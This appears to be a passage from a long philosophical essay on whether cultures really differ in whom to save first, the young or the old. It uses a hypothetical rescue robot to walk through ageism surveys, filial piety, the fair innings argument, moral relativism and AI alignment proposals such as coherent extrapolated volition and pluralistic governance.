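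*Online Supplement for International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes*, by Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair, shows that stated preferences for the young over the old differed considerably between countries in 2019. The average, in standard deviations above neutrality, was 1.05 in South Korea, 0.71 in Japan and 0.64 in China, compared with 0.32 in India, 0.25 in Mexico and 0.18 in the United Kingdom. The most common answer in China, South Korea and Taiwan was a slight preference for the young, while in the other countries it was no preference. Implicit preferences hardly varied, with every country between about 0.7 and 1.0.

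Both findings may be correct. Mexico and other Latin American countries also count as collectivistic, so collectivistic countries could be less biased on average even if South Korea and Japan were more biased. Kurdi and colleagues warn that they did not set out to compare particular countries, and their participants were visitors to a website rather than representative samples.

Some of the difference in stated attitudes between cultures may come from what people are willing to admit. Yates (2025) writes in *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups*, a university report on the same research, that stated bias against the old fell internationally between 2009 and 2019 while implicit bias stayed the same. In the country figures, the stated preference for the young fell from 0.29 to 0.18 in the United Kingdom but barely changed in China. British people may have come to like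 the old more, or they may have become less willing to admit that they prefer the young.

Two survey questions about older people can give very different impressions of the same country. In *Personal values and people's attitudes toward older adults*, only 6% of Japanese respondents agreed that older people are a burden on society, but 41% agreed that they get more than their fair share from the government. In Hong Kong, the figures were 18% and 52%. Someone can think the government gives older people too much without thinking less of them.

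There are also problems with the claim that the West prizes youth. *Americans harbor much less favorable explicit sentiments toward young adults* (Francioli, Shakeri and North, 2024) reports how 1,820 Americans, in samples matched to the adult population, felt about people in each decade of life. People in their twenties had the lowest average rating (6.07) and people in their nineties the highest (7.59). A third of respondents rated people in their twenties below every other group. Social scientists who tried to predict the results underestimated how well Americans think of old people, and those who knew most about ageism made the least accurate predictions.

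Americans who played the Moral Machine nevertheless spared the younger side in about three quarters of dilemmas. The two samples differ, and the Moral Machine's younger characters include children, whom Francioli and colleagues left out. But one person could give both answers, because someone can feel warmly about people in their nineties and still think that a child should be saved first.

Ayalon and Roy (2022) reviewed research on ageism in the Western Pacific and found mixed evidence on whether Eastern cultures are less ageist. That seems right for the East as a whole. It seems doubtful that East Asians privately think better of old people than Westerners do, although the norm that they *should* honour old people may well be stronger in East Asia.

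### Filial piety

*Filial piety* is the Confucian duty to respect and care for one's parents and, by extension, elders. Its oldest sources include the *Analects*, a collection of sayings of Confucius and his followers. In passage 2.7, Confucius complains that people call a son filial just for feeding his parents. He says people also feed their dogs and horses, so feeding parents without reverence is no different. In 4.18, he allows a son to gently challenge his parents, as long as he stays respectful when they do not listen.

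In *Analects* 17.21, a pupil objects to mourning one's parents for three years, and Confucius replies that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. On this account, children owe their parents something because of what their parents did for them, a reason that doesn't apply to a stranger of the same age.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, explains how concern for one's family can reach strangers. In *Mencius* 1A7, King Xuan of Qi has seen a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and told his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius tells him that a king who can pity an ox can also care for his people, if he extends the feeling far enough. He should treat the elders and the young of his own family as they deserve, and then do the same for those of other families.

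Mencius extends the care owed to family to both old and young strangers, and does not rank them. So filial piety may require a man to pull his father from the rubble before someone else's child, but it does not by itself determine which of two strangers he should save. The same applies to a rescue robot, because everyone under the rubble is unrelated to it.

Other passages make it even harder to derive a general priority for the old. In 2B2, Mencius says that everyone honours rank, age and virtue, and that age comes first in the village but rank comes first at court. In *Analects* 9.23, Confucius says that the young deserve awe because they may turn out to be our equals, but that a man who reaches forty or fifty without making a name for himself doesn't deserve it. Mencius's best-known example of a rescue involves a child about to fall into a well (2A6), though he uses it to show that everyone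 feels compassion, not that children should come first.

A later story comes closer to the conclusion that the old should live. In *The Twenty-four Exemplars of Filial Piety*, a collection from the Yuan dynasty, a poor man named Guo Ju sees his mother giving her food to his small son. He decides to bury the boy alive, because he can have another son but not another mother. As he digs the grave he finds a pot of gold, and the child lives. The writer Lu Xun recalled in 1926 that the story had frightened him as a boy, because he could imagine his own father following Guo Ju's example. Guo Ju puts an old woman before a child because she is his mother and he cannot replace her, so his reasoning would not lead him to prefer an old stranger.

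A little evidence suggests that the difference between family and strangers matters today. *Relation Orientation and Ageism* (Zhang, 2020) compared 211 Chinese and 241 American adults. The Americans' general ageism was related to their attitudes towards both close and non-close older people, while the Chinese respondents' was related only to their attitudes towards close older people. This fits the idea that Chinese respondents distinguish more sharply between their own elders and everyone else's, though the study did not measure filial piety or ask about rescue.

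### The fair innings argument

People who would save the young may be acting on a principle of fairness rather than a preference for youth. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) defended one such principle, which often favours the young. He called it the "fair innings" argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. He argued that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life in reasonable health, perhaps seventy years. Someone who dies well short of that has been cheated, while someone who lives past it has had more than their due.

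This differs from saving whoever has more years ahead. Suppose that doctors can give ten more healthy years either to a woman of 20 or to a man of 75, and that the one they don't treat will die now. The two lives will last 30 and 75 years if they treat the woman, or 20 and 85 if they treat the man. Both choices add ten years, so someone who counts only the years gained has no reason to prefer either. Williams would treat the woman, because the two lives would then be less unequal in length.

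Williams was writing about how a health service should divide its money, and he counted years of good health rather than age. A man of 60 who has been ill since childhood may have had less of a fair innings than a healthy man of 50. A robot that can estimate only people's ages would therefore apply the argument crudely.

The philosopher John Harris, who had discussed the idea of a fair innings in *The Value of Life* (1985), gives the main reply to it. He argues that a person who wants to go on living values the rest of her life, however long that is, and that taking it from her wrongs her as much at 75 as at 20. Harris sees some merit in the idea, since dying young is a tragedy in a way that dying old is not, but he worries about treating old people's lives as worth less.

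Other objections are practical. If the fair share is exactly seventy years, a person of 69 has a strong claim and a person of 71 has almost none. A sliding scale avoids this sudden drop but would give a five-year-old priority over a nine-year-old, which few people would accept. Women also live longer than men on average, so a consistent defender of the argument might have to favour men.

Defenders often add that a rule about age is unlike a rule about race or sex, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. Norman Daniels, in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), argues on this basis that a society can treat age groups differently and still treat people equally over their whole lives. The argument is weaker for people who are already old when the rule begins. A man of 75 would give up his place to the young without having had priority when he was young.

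The argument is not specific to the West. Someone who always defers to his elders could accept it, and Harris, a British philosopher, has doubts about it. Two countries that disagree about whom to save might be disagreeing about whether fairness concerns whole lives or remaining years, rather than about whether the old deserve respect.

### Societies that killed their aged

Some societies have killed or abandoned their old people, which looks like clear evidence that values differ. Herodotus describes one such society, the Massagetae, who lived east of the Caspian Sea. He writes that when a man grew very old, his relatives gathered, sacrificed him together with some cattle, boiled the meat and feasted on it. They considered this the happiest way to die. If someone died of illness, they buried him and lamented that he had not lived to be sacrificed.

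Herodotus was reporting on a distant people and may have got the details wrong. If he was right, the relatives thought they were doing the old man a favour. A Greek who killed his father for an inheritance would have done something outwardly similar, but with quite a different meaning.

In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people judge an act as they understand it in their situation, not the bare physical act. One of his examples is lending money at interest. Charging interest meant profiting from a neighbour's misfortune when most borrowers were poor people in distress, but it meant taking a share of the gains when they were merchants who expected to make money with the loan. Attitudes to interest could therefore change without any change in what people thought of exploitation.

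In *Social Psychology* (1952), Solomon Asch applied the same reasoning to the killing of parents. Some peoples believed that the dead remain forever in the state of health they were in when they died. A son who believed this might kill his parents out of filial duty before they declined, to spare them an eternity of frailty. A son elsewhere who nurses his parents until they die may have the same concern for them but a different belief about the afterlife.

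James and Stuart Rachels explain the difference by circumstances instead. Their example is the Inuit, whom they call Eskimos. According to older accounts, the Inuit sometimes left feeble old people in the snow to die. Food was scarce and families had to keep moving to find it, so a person who could neither hunt nor keep up might endanger everyone else. Rachels and Rachels conclude that these families cared about their members as much as other people do, but had to make choices that other people don't face.

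These arguments suggest a way to test whether two societies differ in values. A moral judgment depends on people's values, their beliefs about the facts and their options, so the test is whether the two societies would still judge differently if they had the same beliefs and options. If the son in Asch's example would not kill his parents once he stopped believing that they would otherwise be frail for eternity, the difference was in belief. If Inuit families kept their old people alive once they had enough food, the difference was in circumstances.

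Scarcity can explain why a family could not save everybody, but not why it left the grandmother behind rather than someone else. The family may have reasoned that she could no longer contribute, that she had already lived a long life, or that the children were the group's future. Each reason involves a value, and a family in a rich country might never find out whether it shares that value, because it never has to make that choice.

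Anthropologists who compared many societies found that the same society often both honoured old people and abandoned them. Leo Simmons (1945), in *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society*, found that old people in many of the 71 peoples he covered had property rights, ritual knowledge and considerable power, but could be neglected or abandoned once they became helpless. Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman, who studied non-industrial societies around 1980, explained this by distinguishing the intact old, who could still look after themselves and contribute, from the decrepit old, who could not. A society might support and respect the intact but neglect, abandon or kill the decrepit.

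A society may therefore honour a woman at 65 but not at 80. People in two countries might answer a survey question about "people over 70" differently because one group pictures a vigorous village elder and the other a bedridden patient. The comparative record depends on accounts by travellers, missionaries and ethnographers who did not always witness what they described, and a coder can easily mistake a rare emergency measure for a custom.

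### Differences that survive the test

Some moral differences between cultures seem to remain even after accounting for differences in belief and circumstance. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, describes one in *Ethical Theory* (1959). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not seem to object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that an afterlife compensates them for it, but did not find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably had a basic difference in attitude towards causing animals pain.

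Showing that no relevant belief exists is much harder than finding one. Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that an outsider can hardly ever be sure that two groups understand an act in the same way, and that writers such as Brandt underestimate this difficulty. She has a point, but if every difference in judgment counts as evidence of some undiscovered difference in belief, no amount of fieldwork could show that values differ.

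John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008), in *How to Argue about Disagreement*, rely on experiments, in which researchers can keep more of the facts the same. They discuss work on honour in the United States by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, including an experiment in which employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant who admitted to killing a man. The man had slept with the applicant's fiancée, boasted about it in public and challenged him to fight. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had instead stolen cars because he needed money, the regions did not differ in this way.

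Everyone who got the letter about the killing read the same facts, and southern employers were not more lenient about crime in general. The obvious explanation is that they value defending one's honour more. A different belief about consequences, for instance that a man who ignores an insult invites further attacks, could also explain their sympathy with the killing, but only if they held it very strongly.

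Nisbett and Cohen think the honour code began among herders in places with little law enforcement, where a reputation for violence kept thieves away. Their account explains how the difference between cultures began, but the difference has outlasted those circumstances, since employers who have never owned a herd still hold to the code. Attitudes to the old could develop in the same way. If resentment over pensions has lowered old people's standing in East Asia, that standing might recover once pensions are secure, or the resentment might by then have become a value that people pass on to their children.

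### Questions to ask of a reported difference

Anyone who reads that one country favours the young and another the old can ask the following before concluding that their values differ.

- Did the researchers ask about respect, authority, care, ability or rescue? A country's score for one of these is weak evidence about the others.
- Did respondents give their own view or what they thought most people in their country believe? In Taiwan, the answers pointed in different directions.
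- How large is the difference compared with the disagreement inside each country? If 90% of the variance lies among compatriots, a rule for the whole country will suit many of them badly.
- Which old people did respondents have in mind? They may have been thinking of their own parents or of strangers, and of people who were active or bedridden.
- Did respondents believe the same things about the case? Someone who expects an old man to die of his injuries anyway may choose the child for that reason alone.
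- Did they face the same options? People who live with scarce hospital beds or underfunded pensions may have made choices that others have only imagined.
- Does the difference remain when beliefs and options are the same? Researchers could tell respondents in several countries that both people under the rubble will recover fully, that each can expect twenty more healthy years and that nobody depends on either of them. If the gap between countries closed, it had probably come from different assumptions about the case. If it stayed the same size, a difference in values would become much more likely.

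## What moral disagreement shows, and what it allows a designer to do

Suppose researchers tried the rubble case in Seoul and London with two victims who differed only in age and had equally many years ahead of them, and most people in Seoul still chose the old person while most people in London chose the young one. (The Moral Machine found no such split, since respondents in both countries mostly spared the young, but it makes the philosophical problem easier to see.)

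The designer of a rescue robot would then have good evidence that the two cities differ in values, but she still wouldn't know what to build. If one city is mistaken, she has a reason to ignore its answer, but if each is right by its own standards, she needs some other reason to choose between them.

### From disagreement to relativism

John Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, gave the best-known argument from disagreement in *Ethics* (1977). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes and analyses it. It has roughly these steps:

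1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups within a society.
2. Either people perceive objective moral values, most of them very badly, or their codes reflect the ways of life they take part in.
3. Ways of life explain the differences better.
4. So the differences are a reason to doubt that objective values exist.

Mackie gives monogamy as an example. He thinks people approve of it mainly because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Attitudes to old people could have a similar origin. Rudnev and Vauclair found that old people have lower status where they make up more of the population. It is easier to explain this by how people live than by supposing that ageing societies no longer recognise a moral truth.

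Mackie concluded that ordinary moral judgments claim to describe objective values, and that they are false because there are no such values. A relativist, unlike Mackie, says that moral judgments can still be true relative to a society's code. Someone who gives up objective moral truth could give up moral truth altogether, as Mackie did, so the relativist also has to explain why a society's code has any authority.

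Critics have attacked both the third step and the fourth. Mackie supports the third by contrasting morality with science, where he thinks people disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence. But much moral disagreement has similar causes. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murderers. People also resist moral views that would make their own conduct look bad, a bias that affects astronomy less. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that people have reasoned about ethics without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to conclude that they will never agree.

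Mackie's argument needs disagreement that would persist even among people in the best conditions for thinking about the question. The experiment in which American employers judged a killing over honour is a leading candidate, because they all read the same facts. But nobody had asked them to examine their moral views systematically, and the philosopher David Brink counts a lack of such reflection as a shortcoming too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that confident estimates of how much disagreement would persist are premature, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many regard emotional influence as a distortion, for instance, while others think emotions can help people judge well.

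The fourth step has a different problem. Even if ways of life explain every moral code, that does not settle whether objective values exist. A schoolgirl believes that the earth is round because her teachers told her so, but the earth is still round.

Anyone who argues from moral disagreement that there is no moral truth needs a further premise about what people can find out. The philosopher David Wiggins supplies the premise that if a claim is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. Given that premise, lasting disagreement among careful, well-informed people counts against moral truth.

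A defender of objective morality can reject the premise, but then has to allow that there may be moral truths nobody can discover, which would be of no use to a designer. A more promising reply is that some moral questions have answers and others do not. It may be definitely wrong for the robot to leave both victims to die, although there is no fact about which of them it should save. The difficulty is that careful people who argue about a question with no answer should eventually notice this and become less sure of their views, yet on many of the most disputed questions they remain sure.

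Mackie's argument therefore does not establish relativism, but disagreement may still be a reason to doubt one's own view. Sarah McGrath proposes that a person does not know something if somebody else denies it and she has no more reason to think the other person is mistaken than that she is. Suppose the designer believes that the young should come first, and learns that people in Seoul who have thought about it as hard as she has believe the opposite. By McGrath's principle, she does not know that the young should come first, even if her belief is true.

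McGrath's principle calls for doubt only where opinion is fairly evenly divided, because she does not treat a lone dissenter as an equal, however clever. It would not oblige the designer to take seriously a proposal that the robot should crush the old. For the choice between the two victims, it suggests that the designer should make the rule easy to change and avoid advertising it as the correct one.

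### Harman and the need for an agreement

To explain where a moral code might get its authority, Gilbert Harman (1975) argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* that morality comes from an "implicit agreement" or "tacit understanding" among the members of a group about how to treat each other. The agreement need not be put into words, as in David Hume's example of two people in a boat who row in time without having promised to.

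Harman's theory covers judgments that a particular person ought or ought not to do something, which he calls inner judgments. He argues that such a judgment implies the person has reasons that could move him to act accordingly. These reasons usually come from an intention to keep to an agreement, on the understanding that others will too. Being rational is not enough to give someone these reasons. So telling someone that he ought to do something makes sense only if the speaker, the audience and that person all share the agreement.

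Harman gives the example of a contented employee of a murder syndicate who was raised to respect its other members and nobody else. Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to follow his orders to kill a bank manager. Outsiders can still call him a criminal and do their best to stop him. Critics reply that telling him he ought not to kill may only be pointless, because he won't listen, and could still be true.

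The best evidence for Harman's theory is that it explains why most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. They would not let a doctor cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Harman explains this difference as the result of bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would give far more than they received under a strict duty to help. The poor and weak want such a duty, so the two sides settle on a strong rule against harm and a weak duty to help.

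The same reasoning might apply to age. Old people who control land or ritual knowledge can bargain for high priority, while bedridden people have little to offer. This fits the finding that some societies honoured active elders and abandoned helpless ones, but it also exposes the theory's weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it might be prudent for people with little power to accept a bad bargain, but that this would not obviously give the bargain moral authority. It is also unclear why anyone ought to keep agreements, unless everyone had first agreed to keep them.

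A robot has not agreed to anything, so Harman's theory applies to the people who build and operate it. If a British robot in Seoul saves a child from a collapsed building and leaves an old man to die, the man's family may want to tell the manufacturer that it ought to have saved him. According to Harman, they can sensibly do so only if they and the manufacturer share some agreement. The manufacturer could create one in advance, for example by signing a contract with the Korean rescue service that states whom the robot should save first. The theory gives little guidance on which terms to accept, and none on a tourist in the same building who is not part of the agreement.

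### Wong and the limits on true moralities

David Wong holds in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality can be true, but that not every code a society adopts is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as in many respects the most sophisticated form of relativism so far.

Wong starts from the idea that morality exists to meet two human needs, cooperation and a life worth living. Most people are somewhat self-interested, so cooperation would break down if some people always gave and others always took. Any adequate morality must therefore include reciprocity, the return of good for good in some proportion. It must also leave room for families and other close relationships, because people learn to act effectively and form a sense of who they are within them. It therefore cannot demand impartiality all the time.

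These requirements rule out some moral codes, but more than one code can meet them. Wong thinks two societies can both have true moralities even if one gives priority to individual rights and the other to the good of the community.

Several rules for the rubble case could probably pass Wong's test. A society might put the young first because they have had less of life, put the old first because everyone else is in their debt, or draw lots. A code under which people raised children but could expect nothing from them in old age would have trouble meeting the requirement of reciprocity. A designer who followed Wong would therefore check a local rule against the general requirements and adopt it if it passed, even if she would choose a different rule for her own society.

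Some philosophers object to Wong that if the purposes of morality can rule out bad codes, perhaps they can also show that one of the remaining codes serves those purposes best, and it would be natural to call that code correct. Wong answers that human nature does not settle which code is best, because people can cooperate and flourish in quite different ways. This answer seems plausible for whole ways of life, but it is harder to judge for a narrow rule about rescue, which a society could change without changing much else.

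His view also faces the problem of whose code counts, even within one country. If the American code is whatever most Americans accept, then a reformer who disagrees with most Americans is automatically wrong. Opponents of slavery before the Civil War would have been wrong by that definition, judging by the law and what most voters accepted. A relativist can reply that a society's code consists of its fundamental standards, and that abolitionists showed Americans what their own standards implied. This reply works less well for reforms that introduced new values. A designer who trains a machine on majority opinion adopts the majority definition of a code, even if unintentionally, and the machine may then give reformers' views less weight than they deserve.

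Relativists also have to explain what people in different societies are disagreeing about. If "right" means "right by our code", then people in Seoul and London may both be speaking the truth without contradicting each other. Some relativists, including Wong, answer that they still hold attitudes that cannot both prevail. A designer has to deal with that conflict whatever philosophers decide about truth, because only one rule can be built into a given robot.

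Ordinary people do not seem committed to either side. Psychologists have told respondents about two people who disagree on a moral question and asked whether both could be right. Respondents were more likely to say only one could be right when the two people came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones. Ordinary people may therefore be less surprised than philosophers if a robot follows one rule in Korea and another in Britain, although their opinions do not show that relativism is true.

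### Why tolerance needs its own argument

In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the relativist reasoning that may seem to let a designer simply defer to every society she sells to. He called it "the anthropologist's heresy" and found three claims in it. The first is that people can only sensibly use "right" to mean "right for a given society". The second is that what is right for a society is what helps it to function. The third, drawn as a conclusion, is that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. This conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to everyone, which the first claim rules out.

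A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying only that tolerance is right for societies like her own. But then her reason for tolerance is that her society values it, and relativism no longer supports it. Williams also thought that condemning another society can be a form of respect. The Spaniards who came to Mexico with Cortés were horrified by human sacrifice, and Williams observed that their horror showed they saw the victims as human beings, even though their conduct often did not show this.

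The most famous example of the reasoning Williams had in mind is a 1947 statement on human rights. The United Nations was preparing a universal declaration, and UNESCO asked scholars for their views. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a sharply critical reply, which *American Anthropologist* published that December. He argued that "universal" rights expressed European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperialism. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, but his text later came to represent something like the Association's official position.

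Herskovits had good reasons to worry, because European powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia and had often justified this by claiming to bring better morals. But his case for leaving other cultures alone mixed three arguments. *Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a Pomona College course handout, separates them. The first is that individuals cannot be free unless their culture is free. The second is that Europeans had behaved so badly that other peoples needed every available protection from them. The third is that each culture has its own moral standards and should define its members' rights accordingly.

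Only this last argument is relativist, and it doesn't protect the colonized, because an empire whose own code approved of conquest could cite it too. The argument about freedom does condemn conquest, but it assumes that the value of freedom holds for the conqueror as well as the conquered, so Herskovits was relying on at least one universal value while objecting to the imposition of such values.

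He also had to address aggressive governments, two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany. The statement suggested that where a state oppressed its citizens or attacked weaker peoples, the underlying values of its culture might help its people see what their government was doing. This assumption is hopeful, because nothing in relativism guarantees that a people's deeper values will oppose their government's crimes.

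The American Anthropological Association has since changed its position. In 1999 its members adopted a declaration in support of human rights by majority vote, and its 2020 statement says that human rights should apply equally to all people and that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another. It is hard to follow both principles when a government interprets these rights in a way that denies them to some group.

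Wong has tried to defend a connection between relativism and tolerance. In earlier work he proposed that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If objective moral truth existed, people could in principle justify a good deal of interference to any rational person. If Wong is right that several moralities are true, some justifications will appeal to values that the others have no reason to accept, so the principle will forbid more interference. Relativism thus extends tolerance, but the case for tolerance rests mainly on the principle, which Wong took from Kant, who was not a relativist.

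Even a designer who accepts Wong's principle may not know what it requires. Suppose the Korean rescue service orders robots that rescue the old first. The principle would forbid the British manufacturer to stop Koreans from building such robots, but it wouldn't require the manufacturer to build them, since refusing to take part in a practice is different from interfering with it. But if the manufacturer secretly shipped Seoul robots that rescue the young first, it would be interfering in a way it could hardly justify to the people affected.

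In later work Bernard Williams allowed a limited kind of relativism, which he called the relativism of distance. He thought there was little point in calling the outlook of a medieval samurai just or unjust, because nobody today could really adopt it. In his view, judgment is appropriate when people could actually adopt the other outlook. The designer cannot claim this distance from the moral outlook in Seoul, since she may have to build the local rule into a machine and answer for the result.

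### What societies seem to share

If societies agreed on enough, a designer could rely on the common ground and avoid much of this dispute. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, looked for such ground in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good:

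- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

Researchers searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages about ethics, and coded whether people there considered each behaviour good or bad. Of 962 relevant judgments, 961 were positive. The one exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

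In that exception, people in Chuuk seem to have admired boldness so much that it outweighed respect for property. The exception does not involve a new value, and Curry and his colleagues expect societies to differ in this way, by ranking the same values differently.

Bravery and deference to superiors are both on the list, and the theory explains them together. When two people want the same thing, they can avoid a damaging fight if the stronger one shows his strength and the weaker one gives way. So it is useful for a society to admire the strong and to respect those of higher standing. If this is right, the ideal of youth and strength and the ideal of wisdom and age share a moral basis. Most societies probably honour something in each, but in the rescue case they have to choose which comes first.

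The study provides less evidence about how societies apply these values. A "superior" may be an elder, a chief or an employer, so two societies can both value deference and still disagree about who deserves it. Similarly, warriors and pacifists may both value courage but admire very different acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing an argument of Philippa Foot's. The ethnographers also didn't report on all seven behaviours in every society, and these omissions are hard to interpret. The researchers looked only for behaviours that their theory predicted, so the result doesn't show how much of each society's morality concerns other behaviours.

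A recent study, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, measured people's priorities more directly, using answers from 6,665 participants in 41 cultural groups. Moral concern means how far people feel obliged to consider another being's welfare. Participants sorted 30 people, animals and natural things, such as a co-worker, a foreign citizen, a coral reef and a murderer, into four rings of moral standing. Earlier studies in a few English-speaking countries had found a typical order, with family and friends first, then members of one's own group, then outsiders, then the environment, and criminals last.

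On average across the 41 groups, 11 of the 13 rankings in this order held. Groups culturally closer to the original American sample reproduced its order more closely. The groups differed most sharply over animals and the environment. Dolan (2026) reports in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* that only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

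The participants were university students, about 160 per group on average. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than their grandparents do, so the agreement could be weaker among whole populations. The disagreement about nature, at least, extends beyond students. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, also used nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. Their preprint, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, reports that at least 25% of participants valued nature more than humans, while about 35% valued humans more than nature.

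Neither study settles which of two strangers of different ages to save first. The best-supported ranking puts family and friends first, but this is of little use to a rescue robot because it has no family or friends. Two families with relatives in the rubble may agree completely that people should save their own relatives first, and therefore want the robot to go to different people.

Shared moral values rule out some designs. A machine that treated bravery as a vice, or gave no weight to returning favours, would offend people nearly everywhere. But designers seldom propose such machines, and the hard decisions are mostly about how to rank the shared values.

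### Fair agreement among people who disagree

Some writers think designers can make these decisions without first settling what is true in ethics. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines.

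Gabriel discusses several ways to find moral principles for machines, including voting and other methods of combining preferences. Another is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Venegas Obando (2025), in *The Polymathics of AI Ethics*, gives an example, although he uses it to stress how traditions differ. Kant would return a lost wallet out of respect for the moral law. Mencius would return it out of compassion for the owner and disdain for theft, and the sage of the *Daodejing*, a Daoist classic, would never think of keeping it. An engineer could build a machine that returns wallets without deciding which tradition is right.

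Gabriel suggests human rights as a candidate for a worldwide consensus of this kind. In the rubble case, a right to life would forbid the robot to disregard either victim. Since both have that right, it doesn't determine where the robot should go first.

He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who did not know whether she was the young victim or the old one could not favour herself. If she wanted the worst possible outcome to be as good as it could be, she would probably put the young first, because it is worse to die at 20 than at 75. If she cared only about how many years the robot saved, and each victim had twenty years left, she would be content to draw lots.

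The veil of ignorance therefore doesn't give a single answer. A deeper objection is that it isn't neutral. People behind it must forget that they are sons, elders or hosts before they decide what they owe each other, and a Confucian may reply that most duties come from these roles. People also disagree about fairness, which may mean equal shares, help according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, so those who dislike the outcome may well have rejected the method already.

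Gabriel could answer that no method is free of values, and that he only needs one that people can accept as a reasonable way to treat each other. This is a fair reply, because the likely alternative is that a company decides alone. It also makes his proposal testable, since researchers could explain the veil to people in Seoul and London and see whether each group still regarded the result as fair when it went against them. Without such evidence, a designer can't assume that a principle is fair to everybody just because the people who chose it didn't know their own ages.

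### What humanity would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, took a more ambitious approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a person who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. She picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense she wants box B, and a helpful machine that knew where the diamond was would give her that one.

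Yudkowsky extends this from one person's mistake about boxes to humanity's wishes. He proposes that a very powerful machine should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, and then act on those wishes where they agree. In the rubble case, the machine would have to predict what people in Seoul and London would say after learning all the relevant facts and hearing each other's best arguments.

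Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, object that predicting what an idealized humanity would want treats people's actual disagreements as errors to filter out. They see no good reason to think an idealized humanity would agree, and they worry that a machine acting for it could coerce real people whose views did not fit. In practice, the prediction may also depend on which arguments people hear first or which of their traits the machine decides they would wish to keep, and nobody could check the result by asking the idealized people.

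Yudkowsky does allow for disagreement, since his machine is supposed to hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Some idealization is also hard to avoid, because almost nobody wants a machine to act on a plain factual mistake. A designer could adopt this modest part of the idea by giving people accurate information and time to discuss the case before asking for their judgment.

But if the wishes of people in Seoul and London still conflict after reflection and the robot waits for them to agree, both victims under the rubble will die. A machine built on Yudkowsky's proposal would need a separate rule for urgent cases in which people's wishes don't converge, and its designer would have to answer the original question again to write that rule.

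### Living with permanent disagreement

Leibo and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write here for themselves, would not wait for moral views to converge. They think much AI safety research assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics, and they call this assumption the axiom of rational convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers replaced to obtain other consistent geometries, and want to find out what AI safety looks like without the convergence axiom.

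Leibo and colleagues think the evidence so far shows that some moral disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They don't claim to have proved that people will never agree, and they regard this as a question for research. In their view, courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together by letting people cooperate while they continue to disagree. On this view, the question for AI is how people can live together, rather than which values a machine should have.

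They propose four principles, which a rescue robot could follow roughly like this:

- *Contextual grounding.* The robot has information about where it is, who is in charge and what local people expect.
- *Community customization.* The rescue services in Seoul and London can each set their own rule about age, within limits set by the wider society.
- *Continual adaptation.* The rule changes as people approve or object to what the robot does.
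- *Polycentric governance.* The manufacturer, the rescue service and the authorities each control part of the decision, so that nobody controls all of it.

Developers could still start from one general model. Its provider would keep basic safety limits in place, and others would adapt the model to each setting.

Of the proposals, community customization is the closest to how designers could actually work, and it avoids having one company choose a rule for the whole world. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how far customization can go, and would need a standard for deciding. For example, a community might customize its robots to ignore frail old people entirely, and those people may not have enough influence to prevent it.

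Leibo and colleagues call their position pragmatism rather than relativism, and deny that it means "anything goes". They argue that societies can rely on widely held procedural rules and condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these rules and condemnations as practical ways to protect coexistence, not as timeless truths.

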